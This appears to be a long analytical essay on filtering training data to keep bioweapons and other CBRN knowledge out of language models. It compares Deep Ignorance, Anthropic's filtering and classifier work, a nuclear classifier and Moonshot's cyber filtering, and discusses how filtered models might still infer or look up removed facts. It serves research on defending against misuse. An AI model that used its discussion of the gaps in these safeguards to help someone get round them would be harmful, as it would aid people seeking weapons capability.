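The filter has two stages. To build the first, the researchers took 15,231 papers from WMDP's biology forget set and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The model then judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, but their cutoff was loose enough that a term could stay even if 60 percent of its appearances were in those papers. The final list had 6,178 terms.

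The list flags any document that contains at least two of its terms, regardless of what the document says about them or how far apart they are. It would almost certainly flag our vaccine paper, because vaccine research uses the same viruses, cells and laboratory methods as the research in the forget papers.

For the second stage, the researchers trained a small language model called ModernBERT as a classifier to recheck the flagged documents. In the paper's illustration, the list flags a reminder to cover your cough and the classifier clears it. Nearly all the expert-labeled documents were scientific papers, which are very different from most web text, so the researchers had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had Llama label about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged. Their instructions to Llama favored removal in borderline cases and for technical text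 about Covid.

The classifier splits a long document into chunks and gives each a score from 0 to 1. If any chunk scores above a threshold, usually 0.0105, the filter removes the whole document. If the scores were true probabilities, a document could be removed even if every chunk had a 98 percent chance of being harmless. The researchers deliberately chose to remove too much rather than miss targets, for much the same reason that OpenAI acts when it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability.

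They trained their models in two steps, and could filter each step differently. Pretraining used about 500 billion tokens of web text, or 410 million documents. A shorter step called *annealing* used another 50 billion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as research papers, Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums and practice tasks. The three filters that matter most here are:

- **Strong:** the word list alone in both steps. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents.
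- **Weak:** the word list alone in pretraining, then the list and the classifier in annealing, where they removed 4.96 percent.
- **Extra weak:** the list and the classifier in both steps, with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5. It removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of the annealing documents.

The filters with a classifier remove less text because the classifier only restores documents that the list has flagged. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1 percent to the amount needed for training.

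### How many flagged documents were targets?

The paper reports that the word list, used without the classifier, had a precision of 44.02 percent at a recall of 98.21 percent. The labeled test collection contained 30,330 documents, of which 10,809 were targets. The percentages imply roughly the following counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | 10,616 | 193 | 10,809 |
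| Other documents | 13,500 | 6,021 | 19,521 |
| Total | 24,116 | 6,214 | 30,330 |

Recall is 10,616 out of 10,809, so the list missed fewer than 2 percent of the targets. Precision is 10,616 out of 24,116, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not targets. It flagged about 69 percent of all non-target documents.

This collection was an unusually hard test because most of the other documents were general biology papers, rewritten versions of them, or web pages that the list had already flagged. Without the web pages, precision was 58 percent. A random sample of the web would contain far more pages about topics like cooking and football, which the list rarely flags.

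Precision on the web is nevertheless much lower than 44 percent, because targets are rare there. Llama labeled roughly 75,000 flagged web documents and classified 8,538 of them, or about 11 percent, as targets. In a typical batch of 10,000 web documents, the list would flag 842, of which about 96 would be targets and 746 would not.

If that rate held for the whole pretraining corpus, the strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents to get rid of 3.9 million targets. This estimate relies on labels from Llama, a language model whose instructions probably made it count too many targets. The extra weak filter removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents, close to the 0.96 percent expected from the estimate. This supports the estimate only slightly, because the classifier had learned from Llama's labels.

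The researchers didn't try to measure the filter's recall on the real corpus, because that would have meant labeling an enormous amount of text. They inferred that it was high from how badly the filtered models did on the test.

### What the models lost

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, changing nothing else. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so some text was repeated for the models trained on filtered data to replace what was removed. The computing contract for all the training was worth $476,000.

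Measuring the loss took care because a model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also made a second version in which the model rates each of the four answers separately, by how probable it is as a continuation of the question, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice. Guessing scores 25 percent on both versions.

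The table gives scores from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's page documenting the released models. The last column is an average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | Proxy knowledge, answers rated separately | MMLU | Four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Extra weak | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
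| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

The unfiltered model scored an average of 14.7 points above chance on the two proxy tests, and the strongly filtered model scored 4.9 points above. The strong filter therefore removed about two thirds of the knowledge that these tests can measure, while lowering the MMLU score by less than two points.

The weakly filtered model did better than the unfiltered one on the general tests, but nearly all of its gain came from a single reading test, LAMBADA. Scores on that test varied a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. For example, the unfiltered model scored 63 percent before annealing and 47 percent afterward. The gain therefore doesn't show that removing biology text improves a model's reading.

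The extra weak filter gives the best evidence of where the knowledge was. It removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter, but lowered the average proxy score by 6 points, compared with 9.8 for the strong filter. Most of the effect evidently came from a small part of what the strong filter removed, which fits the paper's view that scientific knowledge is concentrated in relatively few documents. The other eight ninths still accounted for nearly 4 points. Perhaps the classifier missed some of the documents it was meant to catch, or perhaps ordinary biology papers teach a model part of what WMDP tests. The scores are consistent with both explanations, but the difference matters for policy because a better classifier would fix only the first problem.

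The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. When the researchers trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens from the target papers, the models improved but still performed worse than the unfiltered one. The filtered models could still use such information if a prompt supplied it.

Two features of the design make the filter look better than it might elsewhere. The researchers took the list's terms from the WMDP forget set, which includes the papers behind the test questions, so they fitted the filter to the test. They also added extra science to the annealing text to raise the unfiltered model's score, which gave the filter more to remove. These features matter because the forget set is one team's selection of papers and doesn't cover everything that anyone might want to keep from a model.

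In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say they were surprised that removing so much text did so little harm to the model. They now think developers should worry more about removing too little than too much. This seems right for general ability. Other text replaced whatever the filter removed, and a web corpus states most common facts many times, so a model that loses one article about college basketball still has thousands of others.

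The argument is weaker for the fields closest to biological weapons, where a fact may appear in only a few papers, all of which use the listed terms. General tests would barely detect the loss of these facts, and the paper's separate test of harmless biology left out virology because it overlaps too much with WMDP.

### Twelve removed documents

The documents in the appendix are a random sample from the annealing text that the weak filter removed. Both stages had therefore flagged them, though the classifier could have cleared any of them. The sample has two documents from each of six sources.

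| Source | Removed documents |
| --- | --- |
| Research papers | A review of whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease; a study of blood cells from people with hepatitis B |
| Web pages | A report on why the body rejects transplanted lungs; news about oil prices during Covid |
| Wikipedia | A college basketball tournament that Covid cut short; antibiotics that combine two drugs |
| Question-and-answer forums | A question about an error in sequencing single cells; a question about obfuscating software |
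| Practice tasks | Sentences to translate into French, one of them about drought monitoring; an article to summarize about Ebola and other deadly viruses |
| Science questions with answers | Proteins in prostate cancer; making an antibiotic work against resistant bacteria |

The paper doesn't report which terms triggered the filter in each case, but shared vocabulary explains most cases. The hepatitis researchers measured small molecules in patients' immune cells to understand liver disease, not to make a virus more dangerous. But a paper on a virus and the immune system is bound to share many words with the forget papers.

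The lung transplant report is about organ rejection, not a pathogen. T cells, which help the body fight viruses, also attack transplanted organs, and researchers had found that mice without a certain receptor were protected. Immunologists describe both kinds of attack in the same terms and often study both in mice, so a filter based on the vocabulary of infection will also flag a good deal of transplant medicine.

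The filter probably removed the basketball and oil articles because of Covid, which brought words that few people outside virology used in 2019 into sports and business news. The tournament's organizers called it off after one day of games, and the oil story was about fears that the Omicron variant would reduce demand. The researchers had told Llama to leave general pandemic words off the list, but they still found nontechnical writing about Covid to be a common source of errors.

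The question about software is harder to explain. A programmer wanted to *obfuscate* some code, or scramble it so that competitors can't easily tell how it works. Neither the question nor the answers involve biology. Most likely, some computing words or product names resembled terms on the list, and the classifier's scores were uncertain for a programming forum because it was trained mainly on biology papers. The threshold was about 1 percent, so even slight uncertainty was enough to get a post removed. The researchers think most of the forum posts they removed were mistakes. They suggest a similar cause for the translation tasks, since the classifier was trained only on English.

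None of the twelve sampled documents is about weapons. The closest is the Ebola article, a piece of popular journalism that ranks viruses by how many people they kill. But the weak filter removed more than 4 million annealing documents, so twelve are too few to establish an error rate. The sample is also unrepresentative because it takes two documents from every source, although most of the removed documents were research papers, commonly in medicine, public health and virology. The hepatitis study is therefore much more typical of what the filter removed than the document about the basketball tournament.

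### Anthropic's filter

Also in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues described a similar experiment at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They targeted the whole CBRN category rather than biology alone. By their own count, they tried six methods for finding such text, some of them variants of one design.

| Design | How it judges a document | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
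| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, applies written rules about CBRN content | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A much smaller model applies what it learned from labeled examples | Moderate |
| Loss comparison | Checks whether a model specialized in CBRN text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model does | High |
| Word pairs | A very simple model looks at which words occur together | Low |
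| Name matching | Measures how densely the document mentions items on a list | Lowest |

The loss comparison uses the same quantity as ordinary training:

score = (ordinary model's loss on the document) − (specialized model's loss on the document)

If the ordinary model has a loss of 3.0 on a page and the specialized model has a loss of 2.3, the score is 0.7, which suggests that the page resembles the text the second model specialized in. On a recipe, both models would have about the same loss, so the score would be near zero.

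Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing the methods, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer exam questions. They labeled its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU as harmless. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions from a version of the model without the usual refusals.

They scored most of the methods by *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

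F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter gets a high F1 score only if its recall and precision are both high. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* had excellent recall but poor precision, and scored 0.61 on the paper's own test. Anthropic's prompted classifier scored 0.96 and its fine-tuned classifier 0.94, but they were tested on very different documents, so comparing their scores with the word list's means little.

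Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier instead. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of documents.

### Why 2.9 points count as 33 percent

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9 percent of the original score. Anthropic reports a 33 percent reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

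The larger figure is a fair description because, as with the unlearning results, what counts is the model's lead over guessing, which scores 25 percent:

share kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering removed one third of the model's lead over guessing. The percentage drop in raw score would badly understate this loss, because even a model that had forgotten everything could still guess and would show a reduction of only 26 percent.

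The reduction is sensitive to error, however, because it is calculated by dividing by a small lead. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points. If the two errors are independent, the reduction could easily be 28 or 39 percent. The unfiltered model also had a low score to begin with, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a model that starts at 75 percent.

By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 67 percent of the model's lead, twice as much as Anthropic's filter. This doesn't show that a word list is better than a classifier, because the experiments differ in their models, their questions and the breadth of their targets. Still, the direction of the difference is expected, since the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove too much, while Anthropic picked a setting that preserved scores on tests of harmless knowledge.

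That setting was one of several that Chen and colleagues tested. A lower threshold removes more text, and they found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant drop in science, general knowledge, prose or code, though results in mathematics were noisy. Their conclusion that they can effectively separate harmful data from harmless data is stronger than the evidence supports. They selected the threshold after seeing how different ones performed, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is, and a multiple-choice exam in chemistry and biology covers little of what a working scientist would need. Anthropic's later summary of its work on dual-use knowledge was more cautious.

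### Why the best classifier didn't help

Chen and colleagues tried adding the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one because it had the highest F1. The resulting model unexpectedly did slightly better on the WMDP questions than a model with no filtering.

The researchers suggest two reasons. One is that real documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. An answer to an exam question is short, tidy and about one subject, while a real document might be a long paper with two relevant paragraphs, a badly scanned textbook or a forum argument. A classifier that is excellent at sorting exam answers can therefore be poor at sorting real documents.

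The test may also have been too easy because versions of the same model wrote both the harmful and the harmless documents, which therefore differed mainly in which exam the question came from. A classifier could score well by recognizing WMDP's topics without detecting what makes a document dangerous. The prompted classifier was also scoring text that its own underlying model had written. Because the test was so artificial, the gap between 0.96 and 0.94 is little reason to prefer one classifier.

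The researchers' other explanation is that harm may be "nuanced in ways that make it harder to specify via simple prompting", whereas a model trained on labeled examples can pick up distinctions that nobody has managed to write down. If so, the policies in earlier sections have the same weakness as the prompt, since they too are written definitions of harm. But labeled examples don't avoid the problem, because somebody has to label them, and the three biodefense professionals who read 22 papers on viruses disagreed about seven.

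Adding the list of names didn't help consistently either, probably because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents that mentioned them.

Chen and colleagues looked through some of the flagged documents and found that these matched the CBRN information they wanted to remove. But they didn't publish any examples or say how much of the corpus they removed, so readers can't check whether the filter also removed hepatitis studies or pages about basketball tournaments.

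AI companies usually disclose little about how they filter training data. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the training data of its open-weight model but has published little about them. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns, while academic and nonprofit groups can rarely afford the experiments. The oddities in the *Deep Ignorance* appendix are visible because its researchers published details of their filter, and they are not evidence that it is worse than the companies' filters.

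### Who drew the boundary?

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they expect better classification to be "a tractable engineering problem" rather than a basic limit of filtering. They are surely right about the basketball tournament. Everyone would agree that it doesn't belong in the forget set, and a better classifier would keep it. Rathi and Radford later filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much unwanted knowledge while losing less of the rest. But *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with active suppression during training, still notes that false positives remove useful text, and leaves open how much the quality of the classifier matters.

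Someone has to decide whether the hepatitis study should be filtered out before anyone can build a classifier that handles it correctly. A study of how a virus affects immune cells is ordinary medicine, but it also adds to a general understanding of viruses that a person could misuse. A developer who wants to be very safe might remove it on purpose.

The researchers recognize this. They write that drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior usually leaves gray areas, because of dual-use capabilities and because harm depends on context. Then they add: "We do not confront this challenge here". They simply adopted performance on WMDP as their target. (The version of *Deep Ignorance* published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, has a shorter discussion of limitations in its main text, without this passage.)

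This was a sensible choice for an experiment on whether filtering works, since it provided a public benchmark and a ready-made set of papers, but it changes what the results mean. A recall of 98 percent means that the word list caught nearly all the documents labeled as targets, and most of those labels come from Li and colleagues' selection of papers. If a panel of virologists drew the boundary somewhere else, the same list would have different recall and precision. Anthropic's experiment also depends on WMDP, both for the documents that tested its classifiers and for the questions that tested its models, so the two studies agree partly because they use the same boundary.

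Neither study shows how models as large as those companies now sell would respond to filtering. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained as assistants, and both teams measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues had not tested whether their filter's effect would survive further training. They describe it as an open question how far anyone can target harmful information without affecting legitimate uses of the same science.

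In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien is glad that two teams reached the same broad conclusion by different methods, but finds that conclusion hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. He wants to see how the effects change as models grow. One commenter suggests that filtering could become less effective because a clever enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general science and from hints scattered through news and fiction. The commenter adds that a developer could prevent this only by removing the general science too.

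The experiments can't rule this out, because most of their questions test factual knowledge and the models were too weak to derive much. Some facts are surely harder to reconstruct than others. A model can't deduce which mutation turned up in a particular laboratory's mice, for example, though it may be able to derive a general principle of chemistry. To find out how much protection this gives, researchers would have to train a far more capable model on filtered text and test it on problems it could solve only by reasoning from what was left.

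## Can a filter be narrow enough to spare science and broad enough to work?

Filtering looked promising in Anthropic's published experiment, but the company later decided against relying on it for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained why in a post on X in early 2026. He began by saying that filtering is attractive because a model that knows little about a dangerous topic can't help much with it, even if its other safeguards fail or somebody steals the model.

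According to Wei, Anthropic found that removing only very specific text, such as material directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have had to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry. The models would then have been much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth it.

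This fits the experiment by Chen and colleagues better than their optimistic conclusion suggests. Their filter reduced the model's accuracy above chance on weapons questions by only a third, and stricter settings mainly hurt its performance in chemistry and biology. A model that has lost a third of its relevant knowledge might still "significantly help" somebody make a weapon, which is Anthropic's threshold.

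A commenter on Wei's post said that this had already happened. According to the commenter, Anthropic filtered some CBRN text from the training data of its model Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold, but couldn't show conclusively that it had succeeded. Anthropic did turn on stricter protections for Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model had reached the threshold, as quoted in *Deep Ignorance*.

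Wei published no figures, and the claim that a working filter would have to be very broad is a prediction. Wei also recommends a rival method, classifiers that screen conversations, and helped develop it. The account may well be right, but it doesn't let outsiders judge how narrow the narrow filter was or how much was lost by using the broad one.

### Details that would settle it

Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work in *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people should see more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. He asked how much neighboring dual-use knowledge the models had lost for each drop in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages. He also asked whether the company had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

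He also asked whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks designed by experts. The answer could explain much of the disagreement. Answering an exam question often requires one fact, which a filter can remove along with the few papers that state it. A practical task also requires general laboratory knowledge, such as why a procedure might fail, and that knowledge is spread over a lot of harmless biology. A narrow filter could therefore do well on exam questions and badly on practical tasks.

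O'Brien also asked what Anthropic had replaced the removed text with, a choice he calls subtle but important. Suppose a filter removes 40 of the 100 biology documents in a collection of 1,000. If the developer replaces them with a random selection of the remaining documents, biology's share of the collection falls from 10 percent to about 6, but it stays at 10 percent if the replacements are biology documents that passed the filter. O'Brien's team did something similar in the last step of training one of its models, when it added documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. He says this extra general biology made up for most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

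Replacement protects biology as a whole better than it protects the subject the filter removed. If the 40 removed documents were on virology, replacing them with 40 papers on plants and cell division would help a model pass a college biology exam but wouldn't do much for a vaccine laboratory. O'Brien says the results suggest that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous knowledge. That would be enough for most users, but not for the scientists Wei was worried about.

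### One model for the public, another for specialists

For those scientists, O'Brien suggests a separate version of the model. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered text and then make two versions of it. The general version would get the usual final training and go to more than 99 percent of users. He guesses this version might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would first train the specialist version on the removed text and other sensitive material, and would offer it only to registered users, such as biologists.

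The plan works only if a model can catch up on a subject late in its training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites evidence that teaching a model a subject after pretraining may be less effective than including it from the start. Its own method confines the subject to a removable part of the model, so one training run produces versions with and without it. *Deep Ignorance* offers a cheaper option in a footnote, which is to give only trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use documents.

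AI companies already sort their users in this way, but mostly to relax safeguards rather than to add knowledge. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organizations to apply to use the company's main models for legitimate life science work. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar program for verified life scientists.

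OpenAI also has a specialist model, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that the company released it in April to selected business customers doing legitimate research under strong security controls. This resembles the specialist half of O'Brien's plan. In the general half, the public model would lack the knowledge, so a failed safeguard would expose less.

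### Facts that no document states

A narrow filter might fail even if it catches every document that states a dangerous fact, because the remaining documents may still imply that fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this possibility with harmless facts. They further trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances between well-known cities and a place identified only by a number, such as "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 kilometers. The place was Paris, but no example said so.

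A single distance puts the unknown city on a circle around the known one. Two circles cross at no more than two points, and a third circle usually shows which point is right. The examples therefore identified Paris together, though no single example did. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that a nearby city couldn't reveal the answer, and added some random error to the distances.

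The researchers trained the model on 5,045 distance examples for each of five hidden cities, then asked which city each place was, what country it was in and what people ate there. The distances weren't in the prompt and the model had never trained on such questions, but it consistently beat the baseline. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, and identified a rule such as "divide by three and round down" from pairs of numbers. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

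The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the rules, and smaller models did particularly badly on complicated ones. The task was also easier than recovering a filtered fact. The model was trained on thousands of tidy examples about each unknown, while real hints would be few and scattered through text about other things. Its earlier training had also covered Paris well, so it only had to connect a new label to the city. A model trained on filtered text might have no such knowledge to connect the hints to. I think the result shows that indirect evidence can be enough, but not how often it would be.

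Later research has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which researchers trained models to make choices that fit a pattern, such as always taking the risky option. Some of the models could then report the pattern and describe themselves as risky, although they were trained only on choices. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. These experiments mostly concern the behavior of the models themselves or of invented chatbots, so they are only indirect evidence about science.

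Treutlein and colleagues also didn't let the models reason in writing before answering, because they wanted to test what the models had learned from training alone. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and routinely work through problems in writing, so they could draw some conclusions at the time of use that they hadn't drawn in training.

A filter could remove the hints as well as the facts they point to, but each step in that direction makes it broader. Treutlein and colleagues give a description of standard laboratory protocols as an example of text that might contain hints, and students and vaccine makers need such descriptions. This broadening may be part of why Wei expected a working filter to remove so much biology.

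### Reading instead of remembering

A model can also use a fact it has never learned if the fact is in a document that a user supplies or a web page that the model finds. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write multiple-choice questions that an expert could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer after reading the abstract. Their models took the test once without the abstracts ("closed-book") and once with them ("open-book").

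The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as did the unfiltered one. This isn't surprising, since filtering had left their general reading ability intact and the researchers had designed the questions to be trivial with the abstract at hand. Using a difficult paper to solve a problem it doesn't mention would be harder, because that takes background knowledge, and a filtered model has less of it. The test therefore shows that a filtered model can still look things up, but it doesn't show that doing so fully makes up for what the filter removed.

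*Circuit-breaking* did lower the open-book scores. Like RMU, it scrambles a trained model's internal signals on forget text, so the model has trouble using a passage even when it doesn't have to remember it. Circuit-breaking and filtering therefore cover different weaknesses, and the researchers recommend using several safeguards together, though no combination they tried held up in every test. Adding circuit-breaking could hinder scientists more than filtering alone, because a virologist could no longer fill the gap in the model's knowledge by giving it a paper to read.

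In 2025 the researchers thought that a model with a search tool would probably offer limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. The companies' baselines for uplift rest on similar reasoning. In autumn 2026, O'Brien wrote that he had relied too much on the chatbots of the time. He says he knows how to code but still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. If models provide uplift mainly by doing work, removing facts that anybody can look up will reduce uplift less than the 2025 test scores suggest.

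Wei expects the problem to grow for the same reason, as models do more research of their own. Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post argued that even if a filter removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else, the developer would still need some way to control what the model does with text it finds. If that control worked, the participant added, the filter would be unnecessary.

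That conclusion depends on the control working nearly all the time. Suppose a company's screening stops 95 percent of dangerous requests. For the other 5 percent, it still matters whether the model knows the answer, has to look it up, or can't make sense of what it finds. A company that runs its own models then has to decide whether the filter's added protection is worth the science it removes.

### Judging requests and answers

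Wei prefers a control that leaves the science in the model and uses classifiers to check what people ask and what the model replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic specifies what the classifiers should look for. The company writes a *constitution*, which here is a pair of lists in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmless list includes explaining high school chemistry and listing common medications. The harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and purifying them.

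Both lists consist of activities, so they are easier to apply to requests than to documents. A chemistry textbook covers a subject without specifying a task, and it could help with activities on either list. A request usually specifies a task, so a classifier can distinguish a homework question from a question about obtaining a restricted chemical, even if the model would use the same chapter to answer both.

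The harmless list plays much the same role as the retain set in unlearning. Sharma and colleagues found that they had to specify what is permitted, as well as what isn't, to keep the system from refusing too much. Examples from both sides also help the classifier learn where the boundary is. To move the boundary, the company can edit the lists and train a new classifier, which takes far less compute than training a new model on a different corpus.

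The written rules can become very long. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that anyone can download, whose rules include 29 files on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each file on harmful content also describes the legitimate uses closest to the harm. The file on violence needs a rule for figures of speech, such as a deadline "killing" someone, but the one on CBRN weapons doesn't.

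In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), the rules for harassment alone take up more than 300 lines. The researchers kept each rule because some borderline case would be undecided without it. They want the document to determine the answer, rather than the opinions of whoever applies it. This may make the labels more consistent, but somebody still has to decide what the 300 lines should say. The company thresholds for biological weapons are a few sentences long, so most of these decisions are left until after the company adopts its policy.

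### The same boundary in a different place

Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that developers who use classifiers still have to choose between narrow and broad ones. When the company released Claude Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones, and sent them to a less capable model. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic says it did this deliberately so that people in other fields could use the model while the company worked on a better classifier.

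Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, the system then rerouted about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Most of the improvement should be in everyday questions about health, clinical work and education. The company also checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it didn't publish figures for how many the classifier misses.

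The system still reroutes virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says that the model "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." Li and colleagues' models also lost knowledge of virology in unlearning, probably for the same reason, which is that harmful and beneficial tasks overlap. Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. The makers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If the vaccine researchers asked for help with an experiment, a classifier could identify the task but not who they were or what they meant to do.

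Mistakes are easier to correct in a classifier than in a filtered training corpus. Anthropic moved its classifier's boundary in weeks without retraining Fable 5, and it can set a different boundary for verified scientists. A developer who filters too much virology from a corpus has to teach it to the model later or train a new model.

### The nuclear classifier

A private company can't easily write the lists for nuclear weapons itself, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. After testing Claude models in a secure setting for a year, the agency drew up a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list in a form it could share outside government, and Anthropic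 turned it into a classifier.

To test the classifier without either side sharing secrets or users' conversations, Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and the agency checked that the results matched the expected labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent.

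These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts concerned weapons. With a few hundred prompts, there may have been only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five, so the perfect score is encouraging but not strong evidence of a very low error rate. Precision could also be much lower in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

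The classifier flagged harmless conversations when Anthropic ran it on some of its real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and some users were only discussing those events. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* had similar trouble with news about Covid.

Anthropic caught its classifier's errors with *hierarchical summarization*, a step that reviews several flagged conversations together. This made it clear that the conversations were about current events. A document filter could perhaps use a similar step to detect that thousands of flagged pages came from the same month's news, but this would have to happen before training. The method also suits monitoring better than blocking, because blocking requires a decision on each question before other people's questions come in.

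### Models that anyone can download

Screening requires a company to run the model on its own computers, so the developer of an open-weight model has more reason to filter the training text, even if that does some harm to science.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried such a filter to limit help with cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model, before releasing the weights. It removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice tasks used later in training, while trying to preserve general programming skill. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, the model scored 81 percent on the company's test of finding and exploiting software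 flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures.

The filtered model kept about nine tenths of its score and still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot's test is private and covers a different field from Wei's, but the result looks a lot like Wei's description of a narrow filter, which leaves most of both the useful and the dangerous ability in place.

O'Brien considers Moonshot's results weak and worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. He also fears that his own paper painted "a too rosy picture" of it. He thinks a safe open-weight model would have to be unable to learn the dangerous knowledge later or reason about it when somebody supplies it, and that researchers don't yet know how to build one. He expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time, but not once models become more capable.

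## Does it help to sort text by field, word by word, or inside the model?

A document filter keeps or removes a whole paper. If a vaccine study is half immunology and half statistics, a model trains on both halves or on neither. Researchers have tried to avoid this by labeling individual tokens, or by confining a subject to a part of the network that developers can delete.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford removed medicine while trying to keep biology. In July, Roland and colleagues gave each of four fields its own removable part of a model. The table shows where each team drew its boundary.

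| Experiment | Fields removed | Where the labels came from | What received a label | Largest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Beyond Data Filtering* | Biology | Wikipedia's topic classifier | A whole article | 254 million parameters |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | A classifier built for the experiment | A single token | 1.8 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | The collection that the text came from | A whole collection | 5 billion |

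### Expressing knowledge as training compute

Loss is hard to interpret on its own, because reducing it from 10 to 9 takes far less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. All three teams therefore converted loss into *compute*, the amount of calculation that training takes. They estimated how much compute an ordinary model, trained on unfiltered text, would need to predict a subject as well as the altered model does:

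share of compute = (compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss) / (compute used for the full training)

If the share for biology is 0.05, an ordinary model would predict biology as well as this one after 5 percent of the training compute. The removal was thorough if the share is low for the removed subject, and it did little damage if the share is near 1 for the subjects that were kept.

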